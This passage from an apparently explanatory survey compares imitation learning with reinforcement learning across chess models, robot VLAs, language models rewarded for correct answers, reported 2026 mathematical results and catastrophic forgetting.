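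This depends on the players making different mistakes. If all 101 always chose the same move, the vote would be right 60% of the time, like any one of them. If they share only some of their mistakes, the vote's accuracy falls in between. Suppose 30% of positions contain a trap, and each player is right in 25% of those and 75% of the rest. Each player is still right 60% of the time overall, but the majority is right in almost all of the ordinary positions and almost none of the traps, so the vote is right about 70% of the time.

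The chess results fit this explanation. For the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 23% to 30%. The estimated chance of winning rose by only about two percentage points per position on average, but by more than five in some positions, as expected if voting mainly removes occasional blunders. The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in those players' moves and suggest that this is why. Random errors alone may account for the gap between players rated 1,000 and 1,500, but not for the gap between 1,500 and 2,000.

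### Combining what different people know

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, studied other ways a model can outperform the sources it imitates. They invented a world of fictional people and places, had simulated experts write about it, and trained language models on the writing. In one test, 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts and had wrong beliefs about the rest, yet the model answered over 80% of questions correctly. This worked because there were many possible wrong answers. If 20 experts agree on the right answer and the other 80 are spread across dozens of wrong ones, the right answer gets the most votes without a majority.

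This kind of vote fails when people share a misconception, but a model can still do well if people write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 20% in the other's, so each averages 55% across the two fields. If each writes 80% of the text on their own field, a model that copies both at $\tau = 1$ is right 76% of the time in both fields ($0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.2$). The proof that low temperature is necessary does not apply here, because the two experts are not equally likely to have written about a given question. In the experiments, models came close to perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts, as long as there were enough experts who mostly kept to their own subjects.

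Abreu and colleagues also tested a model trained on all the experts' writing with questions that no single expert could answer. For example, one expert might know who wrote a book and another where that author was born, but neither knows where the book's author was born. The model got 34% of these questions right, compared with 20% for simple guessing rules, and over 60% when it could write down the intermediate step. The answers were new to every expert, but they followed from facts the experts had supplied.

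Zhang and colleagues write that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts, and Abreu and colleagues say that their framework does not cover the discovery of new skills.

Averaging the choices of human players can suppress a good move that few of them find, whereas search can discover it. Suppose 1% of players find the best move in a position, 60% play a decent one and 39% play a third. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 acts like a vote by favoring the more common moves, so the best move's probability falls from 1% to about 0.02%. During training, AlphaGo Zero added random noise to its network's probabilities so that its search might try any legal move. A move with a probability of 1% could then receive most of the simulations if the positions after it turned out well.

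Repeating the averaging also brings no further gains. A chess model trained on its own low-temperature games would copy a single player that always makes the most popular move, with no disagreement left to average out. AlphaGo Zero's network, by contrast, had a stronger search to copy after each successful round, and it kept improving this way for 40 days.

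## Robots that copy demonstrations of long tasks

A person who guides a robot arm through making an espresso usually does it well, so the recording shows little about what to do after a spill. A robot that copies such recordings may have to choose thousands of movements in a row, and one mistake can put it in a situation that nobody demonstrated. By contrast, people who play chess online blunder often, so a model that copies their games also learns what people do in bad positions.

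### One mistake can lead to many

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, trained a program to steer by copying a human driver in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space. Adding more laps of human driving did not reduce how often the program fell off, because the laps were nearly all alike and did not show how to get back from the edge. In Super Mario Bros., they trained a program to copy a planner that always jumped over obstacles from a distance. The copy often got stuck right up against an obstacle.

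Suppose the copy picks a wrong action with probability $\varepsilon$ in the situations the demonstrator visits, and each step of the task costs between 0 and 1. Over $T$ steps, the expected total cost $C$ satisfies

$$C(\text{copy}) \le C(\text{demonstrator}) + T^2\varepsilon$$

The bound has one factor of $T$ because the copy has $T$ chances to make its first mistake, and another because a mistake can spoil up to $T$ steps. If $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 1{,}000$, the chance of a run without any mistake is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. The bound then allows 1,000 extra wrong steps, which is the whole task, so it guarantees nothing. If every step from the first mistake on is wasted, the copy loses about 368 steps on average. In a task of 100 steps it would lose about 5, so making the task ten times as long makes the loss about 75 times as large.

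In the same paper, Ross and colleagues introduced DAgger, the method of copying a demonstrator's corrections. The first policy copies ordinary demonstrations. In each later round, the learner trains again on all the data so far, including the corrections of its latest attempts. Apart from a term that does not grow with $T$, the bound becomes

$$C(\text{copy}) \le C(\text{demonstrator}) + u\,T\varepsilon$$

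Here $\varepsilon$ is the error rate in situations the learner reaches, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the demonstrator takes over right after it. If $u = 1$, the added cost in the example falls from 1,000 to 1. If nobody can recover from a mistake, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is no better than before. Recovery was possible on the kart track, and after 15 rounds of one lap each, the DAgger policy never fell off.

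### Why the length of a task need not matter

The classical calculation keeps $\varepsilon$ fixed as the task gets longer. Foster and colleagues instead measure the share of whole runs in which the copy and the demonstrator disagree at least once. This share is the same whichever of them is in control, because they act identically until they first disagree. The copy can lose reward only in runs with a disagreement, and it loses at most $R$, the largest total reward available, in each. If they disagree in 10% of runs, the copy therefore loses at most 10% of $R$ on average, however long the runs are.

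The log loss suits this way of counting because adding up the log probabilities of all the actions in a run gives the log probability of the whole run. With $n$ demonstrations and a choice among $|\Pi|$ policies, Foster and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\text{demonstrator}) - J(\text{copy}) \le \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $J$ is expected reward. The number of steps does not appear. With a million candidate policies, 95% confidence and a reward of 1 for success, 1,400 demonstrations are enough to bring the copy within 10 percentage points of the demonstrator's success rate, whether the task takes 100 steps or 10,000. A neural network can represent vastly more than a million policies, so the example shows only how the formula behaves.

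The result assumes that the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation and that one of the candidate policies matches the demonstrator exactly. The policy must also use the same parameters at every step, as neural networks normally do, because with separate parameters for each step, $\log|\Pi|$ grows with the length of the task. The total reward must stay bounded too, because if each step can earn a reward of 1, then $R = T$ and the loss grows in proportion to $T$. If the demonstrator's actions vary at random, the number of demonstrations needed can still grow with $T^2$ in the worst case, and asking the demonstrator for more labels does not remove this growth.

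Foster and colleagues also tested copies of RL-trained experts on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and found that longer runs did not widen the gap between copy and expert. This is consistent with the kart experiment, where the steering program was a linear function of the colours in a small image. A human driver almost certainly does not steer that way, so the program could not have matched its demonstrator even with unlimited human driving data.

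Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, studied this kind of mismatch in language models. They made experts by training a model with RL on arithmetic and mathematics problems. A student that started from the same model matched its expert by copying the expert's answers, and having the expert rate the student's own answers instead did no better. When the demonstrations came from a source the student could not fully match, such as a much larger model, copying fell well short.

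They also proved that such a mismatch can cause trouble even in a task with only one step. Suppose that in 999 cases out of 1,000 an expert solves a problem by a method too hard for the student, and in the remaining case by an easier one. The student could succeed every time with the easier method, but would have to collect thousands of demonstrations to see it more than a few times. If the student tries the easier method itself, the expert can rate the attempt at once. This helps only if, among the answers the student can produce, the ratings favour those that work. In one test, the same student's score on competition problems rose from 25.0% to 32.8% with one teacher, but only to 27.1% with the other. A robot could face a similar mismatch if its human operator sees things that its cameras miss.

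DAgger and RL on a robot's own attempts both use on-policy data. They differ in what the robot learns from:

| | The demonstrator's actions | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Situations someone else reached (off-policy) | Ordinary imitation | RL on recordings |
| Situations the learner reached (on-policy) | DAgger | RL on the robot's own attempts |

### Folding laundry and making espresso

Many robots now run on vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take in camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Developers usually train these models on recordings of people operating robots by remote control. The company Physical Intelligence trained one such model, $\pi^{\ast}_{0.6}$, with all four kinds of learning in the table (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025).

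They began with tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots, then added demonstrations of the task they wanted the robot to learn. Next, the robot attempted the task by itself, and people recorded whether each attempt succeeded. In some attempts, an operator took over to correct a mistake. A second network learned to estimate, from the camera images, how many steps remained until success. The reward was −1 per step, with a large penalty for failure, so this estimate was a value $V$. From it they calculated the advantage of each action:

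$$A = \sum_{t'=t}^{t+N-1} r_{t'} + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

Suppose the network predicts that the task will take 400 more steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 330. The robot is 20 steps ahead of the first prediction, so the advantage is −50 − 330 + 400 = 20. If the robot instead drops the cup during those 50 steps and the prediction rises to 600, the advantage is −50 − 600 + 400 = −250.

Amin and colleagues labelled each action in the data "positive" or "negative" depending on whether its advantage passed a threshold, and always labelled human corrections positive. They then trained the policy on all of the data, with the label in the input, using the imitation loss or a close equivalent for continuous movements. This loss still trains the policy to copy, but the reward determines what the label means. In use, the robot receives the "positive" label. At the fork in the corridor, this method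 would label the left turns positive and the right turns negative. A policy that copies this record would go left every time its input is "positive", even though 30% of the recorded turns were to the right.

Training on the robot's own attempts and human corrections more than doubled successes per hour at making espresso and folding varied laundry, compared with the same model after task-specific training on demonstrations alone. It also roughly halved the failure rate. Success rates were above 90% on every task except the varied laundry. The T-shirt and shorts task is the best evidence that rewards could produce such gains without a demonstrator, because the extra training used no human corrections. After two rounds of 300 attempts each, successes per hour had risen by 50%. In another test, the robot had to fold a shirt with its collar facing up, which the demonstration-trained policy often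 got wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts, also without corrections, the robot succeeded 97% of the time.

The algorithm mattered as well as the reward. On the T-shirt and shorts task, two other algorithms learned from the same attempts but struggled to improve on the demonstration-trained policy. One was a standard RL algorithm, and the other was a version of imitation that gives more weight to better actions.

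These robots are much more reliable than the worst-case theory suggests. The espresso task has a limit of 200 seconds, and the robot receives 50 commands per second, for a total of up to 10,000. If each command had an independent 0.1% chance of ruining the attempt, only about one in 22,000 attempts of that length would succeed. The model outputs commands in batches, so it makes fewer separate decisions than commands, but it must also be recovering from most of its small errors.

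### Minutes of practice after hours of demonstrations

Newer systems need little practice. Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *EXPO-FT*, used RL to improve VLAs until they succeeded in 30 out of 30 trials on every task tested, with an average of 19.1 minutes of data from the robot's own attempts. A policy with a true success rate of 90% would pass 30 trials in a row about 4% of the time, so a perfect score on one task does not prove that failures are very rare. A follow-up, *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), limits practice to ten minutes and accounts for changes in the robot's surroundings while a large model computes its next movement.

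*Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) trains a policy by reinforcement learning (RL), with feedback from a model that predicts the results of actions. The Zioneer Robot Team's *Z-1* (2026) applies RL to 24 simulated tasks after imitation on public demonstrations. *Find Something You Can't Do* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lets a robot choose what to practise.

| Work | Tasks | Success before RL | Success after RL |
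|---|---|---|---|
| *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies* | Real robot | 42% | 97% |
| *Achieve What You Imagined* | Four, real robot | 43.4% | 75.1% |
| Fang and colleagues | Eight, real robot | 55% | 71.9% |
| *Z-1* | 24, simulated | 67.4% | 80.6% |

These before-and-after figures show that a robot can improve after the demonstrations stop if it gets feedback on which attempts went well. It is unclear from them how much the same time spent on extra demonstrations would have helped.

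The robot that Fang and colleagues built came closest to practising alone. Its eight tasks form reversible pairs, such as opening and closing a drawer, so one attempt often leaves the objects ready for another. A general-purpose vision-language model identifies which tasks are possible on the table and more often selects those with low recent success rates. If the robot succeeds at one task 30% of the time and at another 90%, it practises the first task seven times as often. The same model compares photographs from before and after each attempt to determine whether it succeeded. In one six-hour run, the robot made 456 attempts, and people had to rearrange the objects only 30 times.

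Fang and colleagues assume that the robot can already do each task some of the time. They freeze the original vision-language-action model and train a small added network to make limited corrections to the robot's movements. Amin and colleagues rely on random variation and human corrections to find new solutions, which they consider reasonable when the policy learned from demonstrations already acts sensibly. These robots first succeed through imitation, then use reinforcement learning to succeed more often and faster.

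### What happens to earlier skills

A robot in long-term use would also have to learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) taught a VLA five tasks for a single robot arm, using 500 demonstrations of each. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and include credit for partly completed tasks.

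| Training | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each task | 100 | 97.5 | 100 | 52 | 85 | 86.9 |
| All tasks at once | 97.5 | 95 | 33.3 | 92 | 95 | 82.6 |
| One after another | 20 | 0 | 20 | 32 | 85 | 31.4 |
| One after another, with replay | 100 | 95 | 100 | 96 | 95 | 97.2 |

Training on the tasks one after another left the model good only at the last one. Replay, which mixes some old demonstrations into the training on each new task, prevented this. Storing 2% of the demonstrations was enough to keep earlier scores from falling, while with 0.2% they fell by about 9 points on average. Results were similar on five tasks that need two arms, where the average score was 38.3 without replay and 97.2 with it.

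Earlier tasks also seem to have helped with later ones. With or without replay, the model scored about 11 points higher on average right after learning a new task than a model trained on that task alone. This is a modest example of cumulative learning with the imitation loss alone. However, the model that learned the tasks in sequence also had more training in total, which may explain part of the gain.

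Forgetting is also severe in simulation. *Does Continual Imitation Learning Remain Grounded?* (Raghavan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared eight methods on a sequence of ten simulated tasks. Plain sequential training ended with a success rate of 8%, and replay with 59%. The best method, which adds small expert modules and learns how to combine them, reached 81%. But it preserved the robot's movements better than their connection to the instruction. When given an instruction for a different goal in the same scene, the robot still carried out the original task 45% of the time.

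These experiments do not show that imitation causes more forgetting than RL. Zhu and colleagues mention simulated studies in which RL on a robot's own attempts preserved old skills well. But they warn that simulations can make forgetting look milder than it is, because the simulated tasks are often similar and the model may have seen them in pretraining.

### Working for thirteen hours, learning for thirteen years

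Physical Intelligence's robot made espresso for 13 hours straight, but it did not learn over a long period. It was trained in separate rounds. After each round, Amin and colleagues went back to the original pretrained model and retrained it on all the data collected for that task, to avoid drift. In these rounds, they used a separate specialised model for each task. This method gives good results after one or two rounds, but a robot that learned this way for years would need an ever larger store of data and ever longer retraining.

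A robot can also learn from earlier attempts without changing its weights. *VLRLA* (2026) keeps past actions and rewards in the context of a frozen VLA, much as algorithm distillation does in grid games. Its success rate improves with experience, including on some tasks it had not seen. The robot adapts to a task over several attempts, which is still far from accumulating knowledge throughout its service life.

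Compounding errors are therefore a weaker objection to imitation than they first appear, because enough good demonstrations, corrections or practice can make a copied policy reliable over thousands of steps. But if a robot keeps learning until it attempts tasks that no person knows how to do, nobody can supply the actions to copy, although a person or a camera may still be able to detect whether an attempt worked.

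## Language models rewarded for correct answers

In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check whether an answer is right even when nobody can demonstrate how to reach it. A short program can compare a number with an answer key or run code against tests, and developers can use the result as a reward. This method is called RL with verifiable rewards. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) credits RL of this general kind with most of the recent progress in reasoning and coding models. Researchers still disagree about how much this training adds to what a base model has already learned by imitation.

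### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

The Chinese company DeepSeek published the best-known early example in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its researchers applied RL to a base model without first training it on worked solutions. The resulting model, R1-Zero, writes out its reasoning and then gives an answer. Half of the reward was for a correct answer and half was for putting the reasoning between the required markers, regardless of how the model reasoned.

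For each question, the model made 16 attempts, and the training algorithm, GRPO, scored each attempt against the others:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

If only the reward for correctness is counted and 4 of the 16 attempts are right, each right attempt gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one gets about −0.58. Training then raises the probability of every token in the right attempts and lowers the probability of every token in the wrong ones, within limits that keep the policy from changing too fast. If all 16 attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

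Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and voting among several of its answers raised accuracy to 86.7%. Its responses also grew much longer, and it rechecked its work more often. Some of the gain came from allowing longer responses, since accuracy jumped when DeepSeek doubled the length limit late in training.

### What many attempts reveal

RL could have taught R1-Zero to solve new problems, or it could have made the model more reliable at problems that the base model solved only occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to separate these possibilities by giving both models many attempts. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. For a problem that the model solves with probability $p$ each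 time, it is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

The table shows an invented test with two problems, in which RL makes the model much better at problem A but removes its small chance of solving problem B.

| | Problem A, one attempt | Problem B, one attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@8 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 20% | 2% | 11% | 49% | 99.7% |
| After RL | 95% | 0% | 47.5% | 50% | 50% |

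Yue and colleagues found that RL-trained models solved more problems in mathematics, programming and questions about images when given one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. In one training run, the success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% with one attempt (pass@1) but fell with 256 attempts (pass@256). The base model also gave high probability to the RL-trained model's solutions. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL had concentrated probability on solutions the base model could already produce.

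They also tested a smaller model trained to imitate long solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. This model beat its base model at every $k$, so imitation extended what the model could do, while RL did not. But R1 had gained part of its own skill through RL. Imitation passed that skill on to the smaller model, which is little evidence of how a model could acquire it without a teacher.

One objection is that pass@k counts lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would produce the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counted a problem as solved only if the reasoning was correct too, and found that RL helped at every $k$ by this measure. But luck cannot explain all of the base models' success. Yue and colleagues read the base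 model's solutions to 25 school problems that it rarely solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. The base models also caught up with the RL-trained models in programming, where guesses almost never pass all the tests.

*Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), the newest large comparison, extends the finding to agents that use tools. It compared 14 base models with the finished versions that their developers released. On a simulated shopping task, later training raised the share of tasks that the largest Gemma 4 model tested solved every time from 0% to 26%, but it also raised the share the model never solved in 128 attempts from 12.4% to 44%. The base models had extra software that helped them call tools. The developers also have not fully disclosed how they trained the finished models, so some of the narrowing may come from imitation or from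 training on human preferences.

RL's accuracy gain does not seem to require narrowing the range of problems a model can solve. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, had a small base model write solutions to 120 AIME problems and replaced its next token with the RL-trained version's only where the two models' top choices differed. This changed about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the improvement from RL, which had raised accuracy from 10% to 19.3%. The mixture also solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the RL-trained model. Making the base model begin with the word "Alright" recovered about a third of the gain. But a method that only raised the probability of the base model's most likely solutions brought no consistent gain on these problems, so RL had done more than that.

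### Building new solutions from old steps

As *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out, problems just beyond a model's ability give RL no signal, because none of the attempts succeeds. Training on easier problems first can get around this. Suppose a solution has three steps, and the model gets each one right 1% of the time. It will solve the problem about once in a million attempts, so 1,024 attempts will almost certainly all fail. If RL on one-step problems raises each step to 90%, the model will solve the three-step problem 73% of the time. RL has only made steps the model could already take more likely, but that brings the complete solution within practical reach.

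*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with invented functions that transform strings of letters. The model first learned each function separately. RL on problems that combined two functions then taught it to handle unseen combinations, including combinations of more than two. Neither imitation on the same data nor RL on single functions did so. In a blog post about the work, Yuan and colleagues reply that the pass@k argument holds only for tasks the base model already does fairly well given many attempts.

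In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small transformer on a puzzle they had invented, so they could inspect every step. The puzzle's rules replace certain strings with shorter ones, such as "dff" with "b". The model first learned single steps by imitation. RL then rewarded it only for reducing a long string to the correct target letter within 256 tokens. The harder problems could not be solved within this limit one step at a time. On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After RL, the model could solve problems at these levels within 16 attempts, because it had learned to merge several steps into one. For example, it went straight from "bae" to "a" instead of passing through "bc".

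The same thing happened with a pretrained language model of 4 billion parameters that had to simplify logic circuits. After RL, it solved 57 of 160 problems that were too long for the ordinary method, with 16 attempts at each. Before RL, it rarely solved any of them, even with 1,024 attempts. The RL-trained model also correctly used a shortcut on 7 of 9 circuits, though it had never needed that shortcut in training.

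The results of RL still depended heavily on what the model had learned by imitation. The model found few shortcuts during RL if its pretraining records seldom contained several shrinking steps in a row, even when shrinking steps were just as common overall. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw a similar dependence in an arithmetic task that could be solved by two methods, working forwards or backwards. Models that had learned only one method levelled off at about 50% or 60% during RL. A model that had learned both rose above 95%, because it learned during RL which one to use for each problem. None of the models developed a third method.

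Longer training sometimes helps too. Abdulsalam and colleagues cite ProRL, a 2025 project whose researchers report that a model trained with prolonged RL solved problems that its base model had not, even with heavy sampling. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that sustained training produced a modest real gain in reasoning, on top of a larger gain from learning the expected answer format. But the paper also examined 29 school problems that one small model had learned to solve through RL, and the base model could solve all of them within 64 attempts.

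Most of the measured gains from ordinary RL runs thus come from making solutions the model could already produce more likely. The controlled studies show that RL can go further when the model has the right components and the training problems progress from easy to hard.

### Rewarding successes and copying them

The learning rule behind all this is closer to imitation than the dispute suggests. Let $p$ be the probability that a model solves a problem, which is the sum of the probabilities $\pi_\theta(z)$ of all its correct attempts $z$. With a reward of 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for any other, $p$ is also the expected reward. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

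$$\nabla p = \sum_{z\ \text{correct}} \pi_\theta(z)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(z) = p \cdot \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(z) \,\big|\, z\ \text{correct}\big]$$

The left side is the direction in which RL changes the weights. The expectation on the right is the direction in which imitation changes them when the demonstrations are the model's own correct attempts. For a single problem, the two directions are the same, and the step sizes differ by a factor of $p$. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves this relation, and *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a version of it for a related method.

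Suppose one weight $w$ sets the probability $p$ of going left at the fork in the corridor, with $p = 1/(1+e^{-w})$. At $p = 0.7$, copying only the left turns gives a gradient of $1 - p = 0.3$, and RL gives $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$. The two gradients differ only by the factor $p$, so training on filtered outputs is both imitation and RL. Without the filter, the gradient from the left turns ($0.7 \times 0.3$) cancels the gradient from the right turns ($0.3 \times 0.7$), so a model that copies all of its turns stays at 70%.

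The step size starts to matter when a model trains on many problems, because it determines how much attention the hard ones get. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) works out what several methods maximise. Plain RL maximises $p$, GRPO roughly maximises $\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, and sampling until the model has correct answers to copy comes close to maximising $\log p$. The slopes of these functions show how hard each method pushes to raise $p$:

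| Current success rate | Plain RL | GRPO | Copying successes, with equal weight for each problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 5 | 100 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 90% | 1 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

There is a link to pass@k here as well, because the logarithm can be written as

$$\log p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{(1-p)^k}{k}$$

and $(1-p)^k$ is the chance that $k$ attempts all fail. Copying successes with equal weight for each problem therefore improves a mixture of pass@1, pass@2, pass@3 and so on, while plain RL improves only pass@1. This may be part of the reason why RL-trained models lose coverage. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* moves RL towards the logarithm by dividing each update by the number of correct attempts instead of the number of all attempts. With this change, models needed up to 20 times fewer attempts than GRPO-trained ones to reach the same coverage in mathematics.

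The equation describes the average over many fresh attempts, and real training runs differ from it. Abdulsalam and colleagues compared GRPO with copying successes on the same puzzles. Copying improved faster at first and then levelled off, while GRPO kept improving. They attribute this to attempts that reach the right answer by luck, which can contain invalid steps that copying reinforces. GRPO also lowers the probability of steps that are common in failed attempts. But copying successes lowers the probability of everything else too, since probabilities add up to one, and with enough fresh attempts the two methods would change the model in the same direction. GRPO's advantage probably came from practical differences, such as how it used small groups of attempts and how much weight it gave to hard problems.

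### When judging is easier than doing

RL can beat direct imitation even when the reward contains no new information. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) studied models that learn to write summaries from people's choices between pairs of summaries. A developer can train the model directly to prefer the chosen summaries, or train a separate reward model on the same choices and then train the summary-writing model on its own summaries, ranked by the reward model. The paper proves that both methods produce the same policy under ideal conditions, including that the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of preferences. In the experiments, however, the reward-model method worked better with the same starting model, human data and optimiser.

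Of the several explanations tested, the one that held up best is that judging an output is simpler than producing one. Recognising a good route through a maze requires knowing only where the goal is and that the route must not cross a wall, while walking the route requires knowing the right direction at every junction. A learner that first finds the simple judge then has to consider only policies that would satisfy such a judge. In support of this, a reward model much smaller than the model that wrote the summaries picked out good ones almost as well as a reward model of the same size as the writing model.

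These experiments did not involve answers that a program can check. The argument should be stronger in mathematics, where a program can check answers, because the learner does not have to infer from examples how answers are judged. Each check also gives the learner information that was not in its data.

### One bit at a time

A check tells the learner very little, however. Patel and others have argued that this makes RL a slow way to learn, and *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) describes their reasoning. If an attempt succeeds with probability $p$, learning whether it succeeded provides on average

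$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. This is 1 bit at a success rate of 50% and 0.08 bits at 1%. In pretraining, every token provides feedback, up to about 17 bits with a large vocabulary, though a token that the model already gave a probability of 50% provides only one. Long tasks make the difference enormous. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* considers tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, and guesses that a model writes about a million tokens on each. One result at the end then gives less than one bit per million tokens.

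R1-Zero's AIME score rose fivefold in training that provided little information about which answers were correct. The model made 512 attempts in each of 10,400 training steps, or 5.3 million attempts in total. Each attempt provided at most one bit, so the total was at most 5.3 million bits, or about 0.7 megabytes, which is less than many photographs. This was probably enough because the model had already learned most of what it needed in pretraining. Picking the best of a thousand methods that a model already knows takes only 10 bits, while much of the information in a page of text concerns names and wording that don't help solve a problem.

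A rare success provides more information than these averages. If a model finds a proof once in a million attempts, the check that identifies it provides about 20 bits, and training can then make the model likely to produce that proof. This requires about a million attempts, so an agent whose projects each take a month could not learn this way, since it would get only about a dozen results a year.

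### The mathematical results of 2026

Open problems in mathematics are a hard test of whether language models can produce new knowledge, because no text contains the solution. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, for which the Clay Institute had offered a million-dollar prize. The proof shows that, under the equations of fluid flow, a smooth outside force can drive a fluid to infinite speeds. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours.

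In October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. Later that month, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) states that a Claude model found the core algorithm without human input. In November, OpenAI's systems solved two problems that the researcher Sophie Huiberts describes as the two big open problems in optimisation in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026).

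More is publicly known about how people checked these results than about how the companies trained the models. Many of the proofs are written in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify that each step follows from the ones before it, so people only need to confirm that the formal statement means what it should. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Lance Fortnow describes such a proof for 3-SAT and notes that other researchers posted simpler proofs within days. About 45% of the 722 manuscripts came with checkable code, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Checking mattered because OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error.

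These results refute the broad claim that language models cannot discover anything, and they count against the idea that training on human text limits a model to what people already know. People still contributed a good deal. Five experts, including Douglas and Gross, accepted OpenAI's proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory but wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026) that it rests on earlier human work that OpenAI had not properly credited. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the Navier–Stokes method after hearing of his unpublished work, though OpenAI denies having seen that work. But a proof that builds on known methods, as most human proofs do, is still new.

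The results are much weaker evidence of what imitation can do by itself. The models had learned from human mathematics, and models of this kind usually also go through RL with checkable rewards. The labs then ran them for a long time, and in the Navier–Stokes case they ran thousands of agents at once. Outsiders cannot tell how much each of these contributed.

An experimenter could test whether the reward made the difference by giving a base model the same problems, number of agents and proof checker. Lean can filter attempts during use as well as training, so a model trained only by imitation might find some of the proofs by making many attempts. If each attempt had a one in 10,000 chance of success, 10,000 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of producing at least one proof. If the chance were one in a trillion, all 10,000 would almost certainly fail, and the RL-trained model's success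 would be strong evidence that the reward had made the difference. No known published experiment makes this comparison.

The new proofs are now text, so later models can learn them by imitation, though further training can damage what a model already knows.

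## Teaching one model a series of new skills

A neural network stores everything it has learned in the same weights. When a developer trains a language model on chemistry, the updates raise its chemistry score, but nothing in the loss protects its ability to write code. Researchers have known about this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, since 1989. Replaying old examples protected robots' earlier skills, but people who fine-tune a language model rarely have its original training text.

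Most experiments on this problem follow the same plan. A researcher records a finished model's scores on general tests, such as coding, following instructions and general knowledge, then trains it on a new skill and repeats all the tests. Longer experiments go on to train the model on a second and third skill without returning to the first. Methods can only be compared fairly if they teach the new skill about equally well, because a method that left the model unchanged would preserve all its old skills without teaching it the new one. The experiments usually compare RL with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which applies the ordinary imitation loss to demonstrations.

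### Equal gains, unequal losses

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, used RL and SFT to train copies of a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, chemistry questions or choosing the right software tool for a request. They also trained a robot model to pick up a can, then tested whether it could still open and close drawers. Their RL runs used GRPO, with a reward for success and no penalty for drifting away from the original model. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between learning the new skill and keeping old ones. As the new skill improved, scores on the old ones hardly changed with RL but fell with SFT, most steeply in mathematics, where even small gains came with large losses.

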